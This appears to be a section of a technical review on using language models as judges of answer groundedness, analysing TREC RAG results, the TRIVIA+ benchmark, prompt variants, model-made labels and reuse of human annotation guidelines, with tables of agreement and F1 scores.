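Although GPT-4o and the assessors often chose different labels, they ranked the 45 systems in much the same order. To score a system, the researchers counted full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. *Weighted precision* averages these values over the sentences with citations, while *weighted recall* averages them over all sentences, so a sentence without a citation lowers recall.

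They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the assessors who worked from scratch, tau was 0.884 for precision and 0.892 for recall. The 45 systems form 990 pairs, so a tau of 0.884 means the two rankings put about 57 pairs in opposite orders, if we ignore ties.

Rankings can agree this well because many labelling errors cancel out. GPT-4o gave all 45 systems a higher weighted precision than the assessors did, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order. Random mistakes also matter less when each score is an average over many sentences. Single answers have few sentences to average, and tau for precision was only 0.47 for them, so about a quarter of the pairs of answers were in the opposite order.

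Agreement on labels and agreement on rankings can move in opposite directions. When the assessors saw GPT-4o's labels first, they agreed with more of them, but tau for the systems' precision fell from 0.884 to 0.792, probably because each system's score was an average over 14 questions instead of 22.

The 45 systems also varied widely in quality. The assessors' scores for weighted precision ran from 0.08 to 0.79, and very good systems are easy to rank above very bad ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on model judges for search systems, warns that a larger and more varied set of systems can inflate this kind of correlation, even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. The TREC results show signs of this. On the 14 questions where assessors saw the labels, GPT-4o ranked the assessors' top system fifth, and the system it ranked fourth came eighteenth in the assessors'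 ranking.

The largest gap in the tables, however, probably comes from many missing human labels rather than real disagreement. On the 22 questions that assessors judged from scratch, the system webis-manual scored 0.08 with the assessors and 0.70 with GPT-4o, but the assessors' table lists an average of 1.7 sentences per answer for this system, while GPT-4o's table lists 14.1.

The 2025 results show how a generous judge can still distort a comparison between systems. The organisers compared GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose weights can be downloaded, with NIST assessors on 17 questions. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again found that the model and the assessors ranked the systems similarly overall. The model gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did, but the size of the increase varied.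 One system's weighted precision rose from 0.49 with the assessors to 0.80 with the model, while another's rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, so the gap between them nearly disappeared.

The two kinds of agreement therefore support different uses:

| Use of the judge | Does the TREC evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Ranking a varied group of systems over many questions | Yes, with a tau of 0.79 to 0.89 |
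| Choosing between two systems with similar scores | No, because GPT-4o's generosity varies by system |
| Reporting what share of sentences has full support | Only with a correction, since GPT-4o reported 46% and the assessors 41% |
| Blocking or approving single answers | No, because labels often differ |

Ranking agreement is also a poor way to compare judge prompts. *Judging the Judges* (2025) examined many sets of model-generated labels for the relevance of search results. Most sets had similar ranking agreement (tau), but their label agreement (kappa) varied much more. Judged by rankings alone, most of the judges would have seemed about equally good. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of answers with citations, therefore measures label agreement and ranking agreement separately. It also reports how well a judge identifies the best few systems.

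### A second look at 537 disagreements

When a judge and an assessor disagree, either could be wrong. Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled 15 disagreements per question, 537 in total, and had another person label them from scratch. They also had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, label the same sample using the prompt given to GPT-4o.

| | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the first assessor |
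|---|---|---|
| Independent person, from-scratch questions | 51% | 31% |
| Independent person, questions with labels shown | 52% | 37% |

On the from-scratch questions, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.29 and with the first assessor at −0.03, the latter being no better than chance. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a model judge can be a reliable alternative to human assessors.

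The result shows that the assessors' labels contain many doubtful cases, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was the better judge. Only one person did the second round, and that person chose "full support" for half of the pairs, whereas the first assessors had chosen "no support" for 47%. GPT-4o had given the higher label in about 70% of the from-scratch disagreements, so anyone more generous than the first assessors would tend to agree with GPT-4o. Someone who chose "full support" every time would match GPT-4o on about 36% of these disagreements and the first assessor on about 24%.

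The sample also leaves out every pair on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, so it can't reveal mistakes they shared. Even if both were right whenever they agreed, and the independent person was always right, GPT-4o would have the correct label for only 56 + 0.51 × 44 = 78% of the from-scratch pairs, and the assessors for 70%.

Llama also agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60) than with the assessors (−0.20) on the from-scratch questions. This may not be independent support for GPT-4o's labels, because the two models had the same prompt and may well share the same weaknesses. Both labelled about half of the sample "partial support", far more than either the first assessors or the independent person did, so they may simply have applied the definition of that label in the same way.

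### Mistakes on both sides

The researchers also read some of the disagreements to see what had gone wrong. GPT-4o made three kinds of mistake:

- It treated related terms as equivalent, such as "police" and "security specialists".
- It overlooked claims near the end of a sentence and gave the whole sentence full support.
- It chose "partial support" when the passage was on the same subject but supported nothing in the sentence.

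The assessors' mistakes mostly came from careless reading. They sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage and chose "no support". One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages as 19 and called the relationship "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor found no support. These passages were only a paragraph or two long, and people are more likely to miss a statement in a longer one.

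Assessors also sometimes rated a sentence as fully supported when nothing in the passage supported it. The researchers suspect that the assessors relied on what they already knew about the subject. A judge makes the same mistake if it accepts the UNESCO claim about the Forth Bridge.

Some of the corrections are open to question. One sentence said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the quoted part of the passage described only one such partner. The researchers marked GPT-4o's label of "partial support" as a mistake, but a strict reader could defend it.

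Disagreements with a model are still useful for finding labels to check. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used several models and prompts to look for errors in existing datasets. The more confident the models were that a label was wrong, the more often experts agreed with them. Where the models were most confident, the experts sided with them more often than with the original labels. GPT-4o's replies at TREC contained only a label, so the researchers couldn't sort the disagreements by its confidence.

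A judge's agreement with humans also depends on who the humans are, so an agreement figure means little unless we know who did the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, each rated by three experts and five online workers. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the workers'. The workers' ratings weren't random, since their combined scores were reliable, but they seem to have measured something different from the experts' ratings.

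### Do human labels follow the one-bad-claim rule?

TREC's assessors judged one sentence at a time. In many other datasets, people gave a single label to a whole summary. Work by Zhang and colleagues on averaging bias suggests that such labels often follow the average of the sentence labels instead of the strict rule.

The sentence labels came from models, which make mistakes. Under the strict rule, one false flag changes a summary's score from 1 to 0, but it changes the average for a ten-sentence summary by only 0.1. A judge that makes many errors could therefore make the average look better even if the annotators were perfectly strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated that their comparison holds if the models mislabel up to 17.5% of sentences in AggreFact's news summaries, up to 32.2% in the rest of that benchmark, and less than 50% in DiverSumm and HaluEval.

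They then labelled 492 sentences by hand and found error rates of 10% to 29%, always below the limit for the dataset, but not by much. For AggreFact's news summaries, the confidence intervals in their table reach 22% to 26%, well above the limit, although they write in the text that the intervals stay below it. The calculation also assumes that judges flag faithful sentences as often as they pass unfaithful ones. The judges were prompted to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, which probably made false flags more common and put the strict rule at a disadvantage.

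HaluEval has the clearest difference between the two rules, but it can't be used to study how annotators behave because its labels come from the way the dataset was built. The news site's own summaries count as faithful, and summaries that ChatGPT wrote with deliberate errors count as unfaithful. Some of the news site's summaries contain stray links and teasers for other articles, so the "faithful" labels are sometimes wrong, but not because of averaging by annotators.

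The hand check, which confirmed most of the flagged errors, is more convincing. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% of the "faithful" summaries in the news part of AggreFact, 7% in DiverSumm and 40% in the rest of AggreFact. One of these summaries said Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said their manager was six games from winning the title.

Zhang and colleagues split more than 10,000 human-labelled sentences into about five small claims each. The average again correlated better with the human label than the strict rule did, for all five judges on both datasets. They then reviewed 20 sentences labelled faithful in which every judge had flagged a claim, and confirmed an error in 9. One sentence gave a city resolution the wrong number, and another called a vote unanimous when the source said only that "the ayes have it".

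These examples show that people pass answers with local errors, but they don't show why. An annotator who knowingly accepts a summary because most of it is right gives the same label as one who means to be strict but overlooks a sentence. Clearer instructions might help the first annotator, while the second needs a task that makes it harder to skip anything.

### How faulty labels affect a judge's score

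The annotators' reasons don't affect a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are fully grounded and 40 contain an unsupported claim, but annotators pass 15 of those 40. A perfect judge would flag all 40, and 15 of those flags would count as false alarms against the human labels. Its false-alarm rate would be 20% (15 of the 75 answers labeled grounded), and its balanced accuracy would be 90%. A judge that missed the same 15 errors as the annotators would score 100%, so a developer who compared prompts on these labels could reject the stricter prompt.

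The TREC assessors also made the opposite error, overlooking support that was there. The task may explain the difference. An assessor judging one sentence has to find evidence before choosing "full support", so careless reading tends to produce "no support". Careless reading of a whole summary tends to produce "faithful", because the annotator has to find a mistake before rejecting it. Single-sentence labels still contain errors, but they let researchers apply the one-bad-claim rule with a program instead of relying on each annotator to apply it.

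## TRIVIA+: hand-written criteria, added examples and automatic prompt rewriting

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, an Amazon benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied passages. Here too, a program combines the sentence labels. The researchers used the benchmark to test two attempts to improve a hand-written judge prompt. Adding labelled examples made almost no difference, and a version rewritten by a tool did worse than the original.

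### The benchmark and its labels

The passages come from five existing datasets and include Wikipedia articles, web pages and medical documents. Half are shorter than 2,800 characters, but the longest has 94,000, or about 23,000 tokens. Two open models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7b, wrote some of the answers. The rest came from a large commercial model that the researchers can't name for legal reasons. To find more errors on a limited annotation budget, they kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The annotators found 35% of the answers ungrounded.

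Eighteen annotators gave each sentence one of four labels, much like those in the FACTS JSON templates, and the one-bad-claim rule determined the label of the whole answer. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. With two labels and independent mistakes, pairs who agreed would have been right 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92% of the time, so the annotators probably shared some mistakes. Chen and colleagues collected extra votes to make the labels more reliable. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each item, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. For the rest, they dropped the weakest annotators and used three votes per item. Fleiss' kappa was still 0.46, below the lowest value in the SummaC datasets (0.53).

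### Three versions of one prompt

The hand-written prompt combines chain-of-thought and guideline features but includes no labelled examples. The judge must use only the article and check that it supports every part of the answer. Two short lists define the labels. Stated facts, direct inferences and remarks without specific factual claims are acceptable, while unsupported claims and claims "beyond reasonable inference" are not. The judge thinks step by step inside one pair of tags, then gives a verdict on the whole answer inside another.

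For the *few-shot* version, the researchers added three examples drawn at random from the judge's mistakes on separate validation data. They made the *rewritten* version by running the few-shot prompt through Anthropic's prompt-improving tool. According to Anthropic, the tool divides a prompt into tagged sections, adds detailed reasoning instructions and changes the examples to demonstrate the new reasoning. The news site The Decoder reported in *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console* that the tool doesn't test the result against benchmarks. So when Chen and colleagues call this prompt "optimized", they don't mean that it had scored well on labelled data.

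All three versions of the prompt include written criteria and tell the model to reason and give one verdict on the whole answer. The experiment therefore can't show what the criteria or the reasoning contribute. The automatic rewriting also changed several features at once, and Chen and colleagues print only the hand-written prompt.

The judge was always Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced. The researchers also tested the prompts on three other question-answering datasets: part of RAGTruth, the small Dolly (NC) set, and part of HaluEval, for which ChatGPT wrote wrong answers on request. F1, precision and recall in this table are for the ungrounded label, so precision is the share of flagged answers that people also found ungrounded.

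| Dataset | Prompt | F1 | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ | hand-written | 0.694 | 0.601 | 0.821 | 76.6% |
| | few-shot | 0.692 | 0.585 | 0.848 | 76.4% |
| | rewritten | 0.670 | 0.564 | 0.826 | 74.3% |
| RAGTruth | hand-written | 0.617 | 0.482 | 0.856 | 82.5% |
| | few-shot | 0.628 | 0.490 | 0.875 | 83.6% |
| | rewritten | 0.538 | 0.373 | 0.963 | 80.0% |
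| Dolly (NC) | hand-written | 0.651 | 0.646 | 0.655 | 69.2% |
| | few-shot | 0.646 | 0.569 | 0.748 | 66.0% |
| | rewritten | 0.645 | 0.546 | 0.788 | 64.6% |
| HaluEval | hand-written | 0.825 | 0.783 | 0.872 | 81.5% |
| | few-shot | 0.828 | 0.772 | 0.892 | 81.4% |
| | rewritten | 0.843 | 0.790 | 0.903 | 83.2% |

The TRIVIA+ scores are consistent with a test set of 224 ungrounded and 421 grounded answers. With the hand-written prompt, the judge caught 184 ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 122 grounded ones. With the few-shot prompt, it caught 190 and wrongly flagged 135. With the rewritten prompt, it caught 185 and wrongly flagged 143, which is one more error caught and 21 more false alarms than with the hand-written prompt.

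The rewritten prompt did best on HaluEval and had the lowest F1 on the other three sets, so HaluEval would have been a poor guide for choosing a prompt. Errors that a model makes on request also seem easier to recognise than natural ones. A small model that Chen and colleagues trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+.

### What the rewritten prompt would mean for a user

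On RAGTruth, rewriting the prompt raised recall to 0.963 but cut precision to 0.373. The scores fit 160 ungrounded and 716 grounded answers, which gives these counts:

| | Hand-written | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers caught | 137 | 154 |
| Grounded answers flagged | 147 | 259 |
| All flagged answers | 284 | 413 |
| Ungrounded answers among those passed | 23 of 592 (3.9%) | 6 of 463 (1.3%) |

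Someone who checks every flagged answer by hand would read 129 more answers to find 17 more errors. A system that blocks flagged answers automatically would withhold 36% of the good ones instead of 21%.

Flags would be even less reliable where ungrounded answers are rarer. If 5% of answers were ungrounded and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 18% of the hand-written prompt's flags would be correct, and 12% of the rewritten prompt's.

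### Why the three examples did so little

About three-quarters of the hand-written prompt's mistakes on TRIVIA+ were false alarms, so a random sample of mistakes would usually contain more good answers wrongly rejected than errors missed. With such examples in the prompt, the judge flagged more answers than before, though one might expect them to make it more lenient.

In another test, the researchers changed 15% of the labels at random before choosing the examples. About a third of the judge's apparent mistakes would then have been labelling errors, but the few-shot F1 on TRIVIA+ fell only from 0.692 to 0.687. The judge seems to have learned little from the examples, whether or not their labels were correct.

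Examples helped much more in an earlier study by Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), *Verifying the Verifiers*. Their prompt had nine examples with checked reasoning, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". All but one of the models tested scored higher with this prompt than with a prompt that had no examples, and GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 83.3 to 87.3. The choice of examples mattered little for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets made in the same way.

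The two teams used different numbers of examples, chose them in different ways, and added them to different prompts. Six of Seo and colleagues' nine examples were ungrounded, and GPT-4o became stricter with them. For instance, it accepted 57% of ambiguously worded statements, down from 83%. Greater strictness can help a lenient judge, but Chen and colleagues' judge was already flagging 29% of the good answers in TRIVIA+. Their examples also couldn't include the article-specific human notes behind the large gains that Tamber and colleagues found.

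### Optimisers that test their prompts

Some automatic optimisers do score candidate prompts on labelled answers. Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) tried several in *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms*, with GPT-4o as the judge and 750 labelled answers for training. The most accurate, MIPROv2, which searches for good instructions and examples together, raised test accuracy from 80.9% to 85.9%. But the paper also reports a micro-F1 of 81.9% for the MIPROv2 prompt. Micro-F1 should equal accuracy in a task with two labels, so the real gain may be only one percentage point.

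Despite the overall gain, results also got worse on some of the data. Of 35 RAGTruth answers, GPT-4o judged 32 correctly with the original prompt and at most 30 with any optimised prompt. The researchers suspect that the optimisers favoured examples from sources on which the judge already did well.

Other results are mixed too. In *RAGalyst* (2025), no optimiser improved on a handwritten prompt for judging whether a passage can answer a question. Optimisers that revise prompts after failures can also lower scores when there are few examples. In a *MAGE* (2026) test that didn't involve judges, one such optimiser, trained on 30 examples, lowered a model's score from 62.4% to 34.0%.

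Even a good prompt may need revising as the answers being judged change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated prompts for judging bias, toxicity and personalisation in customer-service chats. The updates could restore a judge's agreement with people, but no optimiser was best in every setting. The researchers also warn that fixing known failures can break cases the judge used to handle well.

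### Long passages

All three prompts had lower F1 scores on TRIVIA+ passages of more than 5,000 characters, or roughly 1,250 tokens.

| Passage length (characters) | Share ungrounded | Hand-written | Few-shot | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 40.0% | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.701 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 36.6% | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.725 |
| Over 5,000 | 27.8% | 0.621 | 0.594 | 0.535 |

The hand-written prompt's F1 fell from 0.712 on short passages to 0.621 on long ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that long passages sharply reduce performance, but ungrounded answers were also rarer for these passages, which lowers F1 even if the judge's error rates stay the same. With the same error rates at every length, F1 would have fallen by the same amount, from about 0.73 to 0.64, so the drop isn't evidence that length made this judge less accurate.

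The rewritten prompt probably did have trouble with long passages. The same calculation predicts an F1 of 0.61 for this prompt, well above the actual 0.535. The examples and extra instructions may have given the judge too much text to process well. The evidence is limited, though, because only about 200 answers in the test set involve long passages, and about 55 of those are ungrounded.

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) gives more direct evidence that length matters. Most models in that study were less accurate with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of text than with 2,000, even though the text contained the necessary evidence.

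Newer judges may handle long documents better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 chose the better of two responses about 81% of the time at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A much smaller model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to about 58% between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. But choosing between two responses is a different task from checking one against its source, so GPT-5.6 might still miss an unsupported detail in a long document.

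### Labels made by a model

Human labels for long passages are expensive, so developers often have a model label their test data. To test the effect of this, Chen and colleagues scored the same judges against human labels and against labels a model had made with the hand-written prompt. Each cell gives F1 and then accuracy on TRIVIA+.

| Judge | Human labels | Model-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 0.692 / 73.8% | 0.929 / 93.0% |
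| Rewritten prompt | 0.670 / 71.8% | 0.912 / 91.3% |
| Small trained model | 0.663 / 72.7% | 0.708 / 68.5% |

The few-shot judge's F1 was much higher on the model-made labels because those labels contain many of its own mistakes. The published scores are exactly what they would be if the labels were the verdicts of the judge with the hand-written prompt. In that case, the 93.0% only measures how often the judge gave the same verdict after three examples were added.

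By the human labels, the hand-written prompt was wrong on 162 of the 645 test answers and the few-shot prompt on 143 of them. If their mistakes had been independent, the two prompts would have shared only about 42. Under model-made labels, these shared mistakes count as correct verdicts.

By the same calculation, adding examples corrected 19 verdicts on individual answers and made 26 correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rewriting the prompt corrected 18 and made 38 wrong. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the rewritten prompt was probably worse on TRIVIA+.

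Model-made labels can also exaggerate the gap between two judges. On human labels, the few-shot judge was 1 point more accurate than the small trained model, but on model-made labels its lead was more than 24 points. A developer who labels test data with the current judge would see high scores for almost any small change to its prompt, whether or not the change helped. Seo and colleagues used four models to help find labelling mistakes in their data, and left those models out of their main ranking to avoid this kind of bias.

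## Giving the judge the human annotators' guidelines

The judge at TREC used almost the same definitions as the assessors, but the researchers didn't test a shorter prompt for comparison. Kotonya, Krishnasamy and colleagues (2023), in *Little Giants*, had tried both kinds of prompt a year earlier, in a competition to judge news summaries with freely available models. Their judge, orca_mini_v3_7B, was tiny by today's standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The task was also broader than groundedness, because the judge had to predict the average of four human ratings from SummEval (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), and only consistency concerns support from the article.

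The short prompt named the four qualities and asked for one overall score. A longer prompt reproduced the instructions given to SummEval's expert annotators, including a definition of each quality. Other prompts guided the model through the evaluation step by step. To compare the prompts, the researchers computed Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the human scores on 1,280 summaries.

| Prompt | Kendall's tau |
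|---|---|
| Short, scores from 1 to 5 | 0.321 |
| Competition organisers' short prompt | 0.307 |
| Annotators' instructions with chain of thought | 0.284 |
| Chain of thought alone | 0.248 |

Kotonya and colleagues had expected the annotators' instructions to work best, but the short prompt did better under either of the paper's two conflicting labels for the instructions. The results table lists them under one prompt number, while the appendix prints them under another, which scored 0.248. As printed, the instructions also put each rating before its explanation, so they don't make the judge reason first.

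The rating scale mattered far more than the instructions. With a short prompt and scores from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, tau was 0.31. With steps of five, it was −0.02, about the same as random scoring. Five of the eight short prompts had a tau close to zero, so a short prompt was a good choice only after the team had found a scale that suited the model.

*Which is better?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), from the same competition, reports the opposite result with the same model and data. A prompt based on SummEval's annotation guidelines raised tau from 0.250 to 0.309 on that model, and from 0.304 to 0.434 on a 13-billion-parameter model. The two teams' guideline prompts performed similarly on the smaller model, so the disagreement comes mostly from their short prompts. Kotonya and colleagues used the best of eight, while Kim and colleagues used the organisers' template.

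Part of the larger model's gain may also have come from a clearer task. When the judge scored the four qualities separately and a program averaged them, the short prompt reached 0.389 and the guideline prompt 0.447, a gap less than half the original size. Adding one labelled example to the guideline prompt lowered both models' scores, whichever example the team chose.

The guidelines leave room for interpretation. SummEval's annotators had to check that a summary "does not make up untrue information". The claim that the Forth Bridge is a UNESCO site is true, so a judge could follow this instruction and accept the claim even if the source passage doesn't mention it.

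### Naming the criterion or explaining it

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) varied the amount of instruction more systematically. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, they gave each judge three prompts. The first was a generic request for a quality score from 1 to 5. The second added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third also defined the criterion and described what earned each score. None included a labelled example or a request for reasoning. The researchers averaged 20 replies per item and measured the correlation with human scores on eight datasets.

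Most of the 34 criteria in these datasets, such as fluency, empathy and how surprising a story is, have little to do with groundedness. But one dataset, TopicalChat, has human scores for a criterion called groundedness. Each cell gives the correlations for the generic prompt, the criterion name and the full rubric, in that order.

| Judge | All criteria | Groundedness only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414, 0.468, 0.469 | 0.363, 0.365, 0.318 |
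| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269, 0.310, 0.313 | 0.227, 0.242, 0.274 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299, 0.349, 0.367 | 0.301, 0.288, 0.301 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324, 0.367, 0.334 | 0.260, 0.263, 0.249 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256, 0.294, 0.352 | 0.180, 0.226, 0.180 |
| Mistral | 0.261, 0.259, 0.311 | 0.154, 0.126, 0.102 |

Across all criteria, GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.054 from the criterion's name and almost nothing from the rubric. The name identifies what to assess, and a strong model can apparently already interpret the common criteria fairly well. Rubrics helped more with unusual criteria and material. On one set of generated stories, the average correlation rose from 0.273 with the name to 0.340 with the rubric.

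For groundedness, four of the six judges did worse with the rubric than with the criterion's name alone. This is the closest the study comes to testing a guideline prompt for faithfulness, but it is weak evidence. Murugadoss and colleagues report no margins of error for the correlations and don't print the groundedness rubric. They also class groundedness as a relevance criterion, so the human scores may not show whether every claim in a reply had support. A rubric with five graded scores is quite different from a list of rules for borderline cases.

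### Steadier verdicts, less agreement

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) tested prompts on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Three judges (Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B) compared each answer with a reference answer and replied "True" or "False". This tests correctness rather than faithfulness, because an answer can agree with a short reference and still contain claims the reference doesn't support.

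The original prompt asked for a verdict and then a brief explanation. The *detailed* prompt added a definition of truth. The *open* and *close* prompts dropped the explanation, and the *close* prompt also told the judge to choose "only" one of the two words. The table shows how well the judges agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa) and how well their majority verdict agreed with the human majority (Cohen's kappa).

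| Prompt | Among the judges | Judges' majority and people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Open | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Detailed | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Close | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Mistral changed 18% of its original verdicts with the open prompt and fewer with the detailed one. But agreement among the judges was lowest with the detailed prompt.

Both can be true because we measure steadiness by comparing a judge's verdicts with its own earlier ones, and agreement by comparing them with other judges' verdicts. Suppose two judges give the same verdict on 90 of 100 answers. If a new prompt makes both of them change the same 18 verdicts, they still agree on 90. A prompt that makes each judge change only five verdicts lowers their agreement to 80 if those changes fall on different answers, all of which the judges had agreed on.

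The judges' agreement with people can change independently of their agreement with each other. Their majority vote matched people better with the detailed prompt than with the open one, even though the judges agreed less among themselves. Both were possible because a majority vote doesn't reflect a single judge's dissent.

The fairest comparison is between the original and detailed prompts, which differ only in that the detailed one includes the definition. All three judges agreed less with people when given the definition. Mistral's kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.56, GPT-3.5's from 0.68 to 0.62 and Llama's from 0.77 to 0.66. But the test is small. As printed, the open and close prompts differ by little more than the word "only", yet their majority verdicts are further apart (0.66 and 0.79) than those of the original and detailed prompts.

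This definition could also have hurt because the human annotators followed a different rule. Under the definition, judges should count an answer as true if it describes "the literal truth about the real world". The annotators' rule was to pass an answer that addressed the question and agreed with the reference. For example, one question was which subjects Einstein flunked, and the reference was that he did very well in school. The model correctly answered that he flunked nothing, but added that he went to a Lithuanian primary school in Munich, when the school was actually Catholic. This answer would probably pass under the annotators' rule, but a judge that applied the detailed prompt correctly should fail it.

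### One borderline rule: rounded numbers

The same problem arises in judging groundedness whenever the prompt's rule for a borderline case differs from the annotators' rule. Rounding is a simple example, though none of the experiments described here tested a rounding rule separately. Suppose the source passage gives the length of the Forth Bridge as 2,467 metres.

| Answer | Exact figures only | Accept correct rounding | Accept rounding only with a word such as "about" |
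|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is about 2.5 km long." | ungrounded | grounded | grounded |
| "The bridge is 2.5 km long." | ungrounded | grounded | ungrounded |
| "The bridge is nearly 3 km long." | ungrounded | ungrounded | ungrounded |

All three rules are reasonable. A newspaper might accept correct rounding, while an engineer might want exact figures. "Correct rounding" also needs a definition, for example that the source figure, rounded to the answer's precision, must equal the answer's figure. Under that definition, 2,467 metres becomes 2.5 km to one decimal place but 2 km to the nearest kilometre, so the last answer fails.

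Now suppose that 100 answers include 70 that are clearly grounded, 20 that are clearly ungrounded and 10 whose only questionable feature is a correctly rounded number. The judge makes no mistakes except where its rounding rule differs from the annotators'. Its balanced accuracy would then be:

| Judge's rule | Annotators accept rounding | Annotators require exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Accept correct rounding | 100% | 83.3% |
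| Exact figures only | 93.8% | 100% |
| No rule, accepts half of the rounded numbers | 96.9% | 91.7% |

Giving the judge the annotators' rule helps, but giving it the wrong rule is worse than giving it none, because a judge without a rule is inconsistent and sometimes agrees with the annotators, while one with the wrong rule consistently disagrees with them. The loss is larger in the top right cell because there are fewer ungrounded answers than grounded ones. The judge there misses 10 of 30 ungrounded answers, whereas under the opposite mismatch it wrongly flags 10 of 80 grounded ones.

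These scores don't show which rounding rule is better. A company that needs exact figures but whose annotators accepted rounding should correct its test labels before comparing prompts. Some of the extra false alarms from the stricter FACTS rules may also come from labels based on looser rules.

### Reusing and revising the annotators' own guidelines

The safest way to give a judge the same rules as the annotators is to start from the annotators' document. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, tested this on the NCBI Disease Corpus, a set of medical abstracts in which experts marked disease names. The task is to find and classify phrases, so it does not directly test judgments of groundedness. But the guidelines are detailed, and the human labels follow them.

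The researchers first gave GPT-4o a short prompt that only named the four categories of disease mention, then added the full guidelines. They next had GPT-4o revise the guidelines after comparing its labels with the experts' on a sample of five documents. In a separate condition, a person made the revisions. The strict F1 score counts a mention only if both its wording and category are right, while the lenient score accepts any overlap and ignores the category.

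| Instructions | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Annotators' guidelines | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Guidelines revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Guidelines revised by a person | 0.58 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o could find most of the diseases without guidelines, but it lacked the corpus's conventions. For instance, "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families" belongs in a category for disease names that modify another noun, and "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes" counts as one composite mention. A model could not work out these conventions from medical knowledge alone. Rules for judging faithfulness, such as how to treat rounding and outside knowledge, are conventions of the same sort.

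Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, turned the revisions into a more careful cycle:

1. The model labels ten documents using the current guidelines.
2. A program compares its labels with the expert ones and groups the disagreements by type.
3. The model studies the largest group beside cases it got right, and describes what separates them.
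4. It turns this description into one general rule with a condition, an instruction and an exception.
5. It adds the rule to the guidelines, with instructions not to change the cases that were already correct.
6. The model labels the ten documents again. The cycle stops when F1 reaches 0.9 or a revision brings no improvement, and in the second case the program discards the last revision.

The researchers then tested the guidelines on 100 other documents from each of three biomedical datasets. These are the strict F1 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5:

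| Dataset | Short prompt | Annotators' guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BioRED (six types of entity) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The original guidelines produced large gains on the NCBI corpus, 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for a DeepSeek reasoning model. The gains on the other two datasets were much smaller, perhaps because "chemical" and "disease" are easier to understand without guidelines than the four NCBI categories. Similarly, Murugadoss and colleagues' rubrics helped most with criteria whose names didn't explain much.

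Revising the guidelines usually added only 0.01 to 0.03. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini on all three datasets, for GPT-5 only on BioRED, and for DeepSeek on none. Two rounds of revision for GPT-5 on BioRED cost about $4 and took 28 minutes.

A new rule can also cause new errors. GPT-5 had missed the items in a list of symptoms, "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature", which the experts had marked as diseases. The first revision added a rule to mark such lists, and missed mentions in that category fell from seven to one in the ten documents. But the model then marked "copper accumulation", which the experts had left unmarked, in a description of Wilson's disease, even though the rule had an exception for biological processes.

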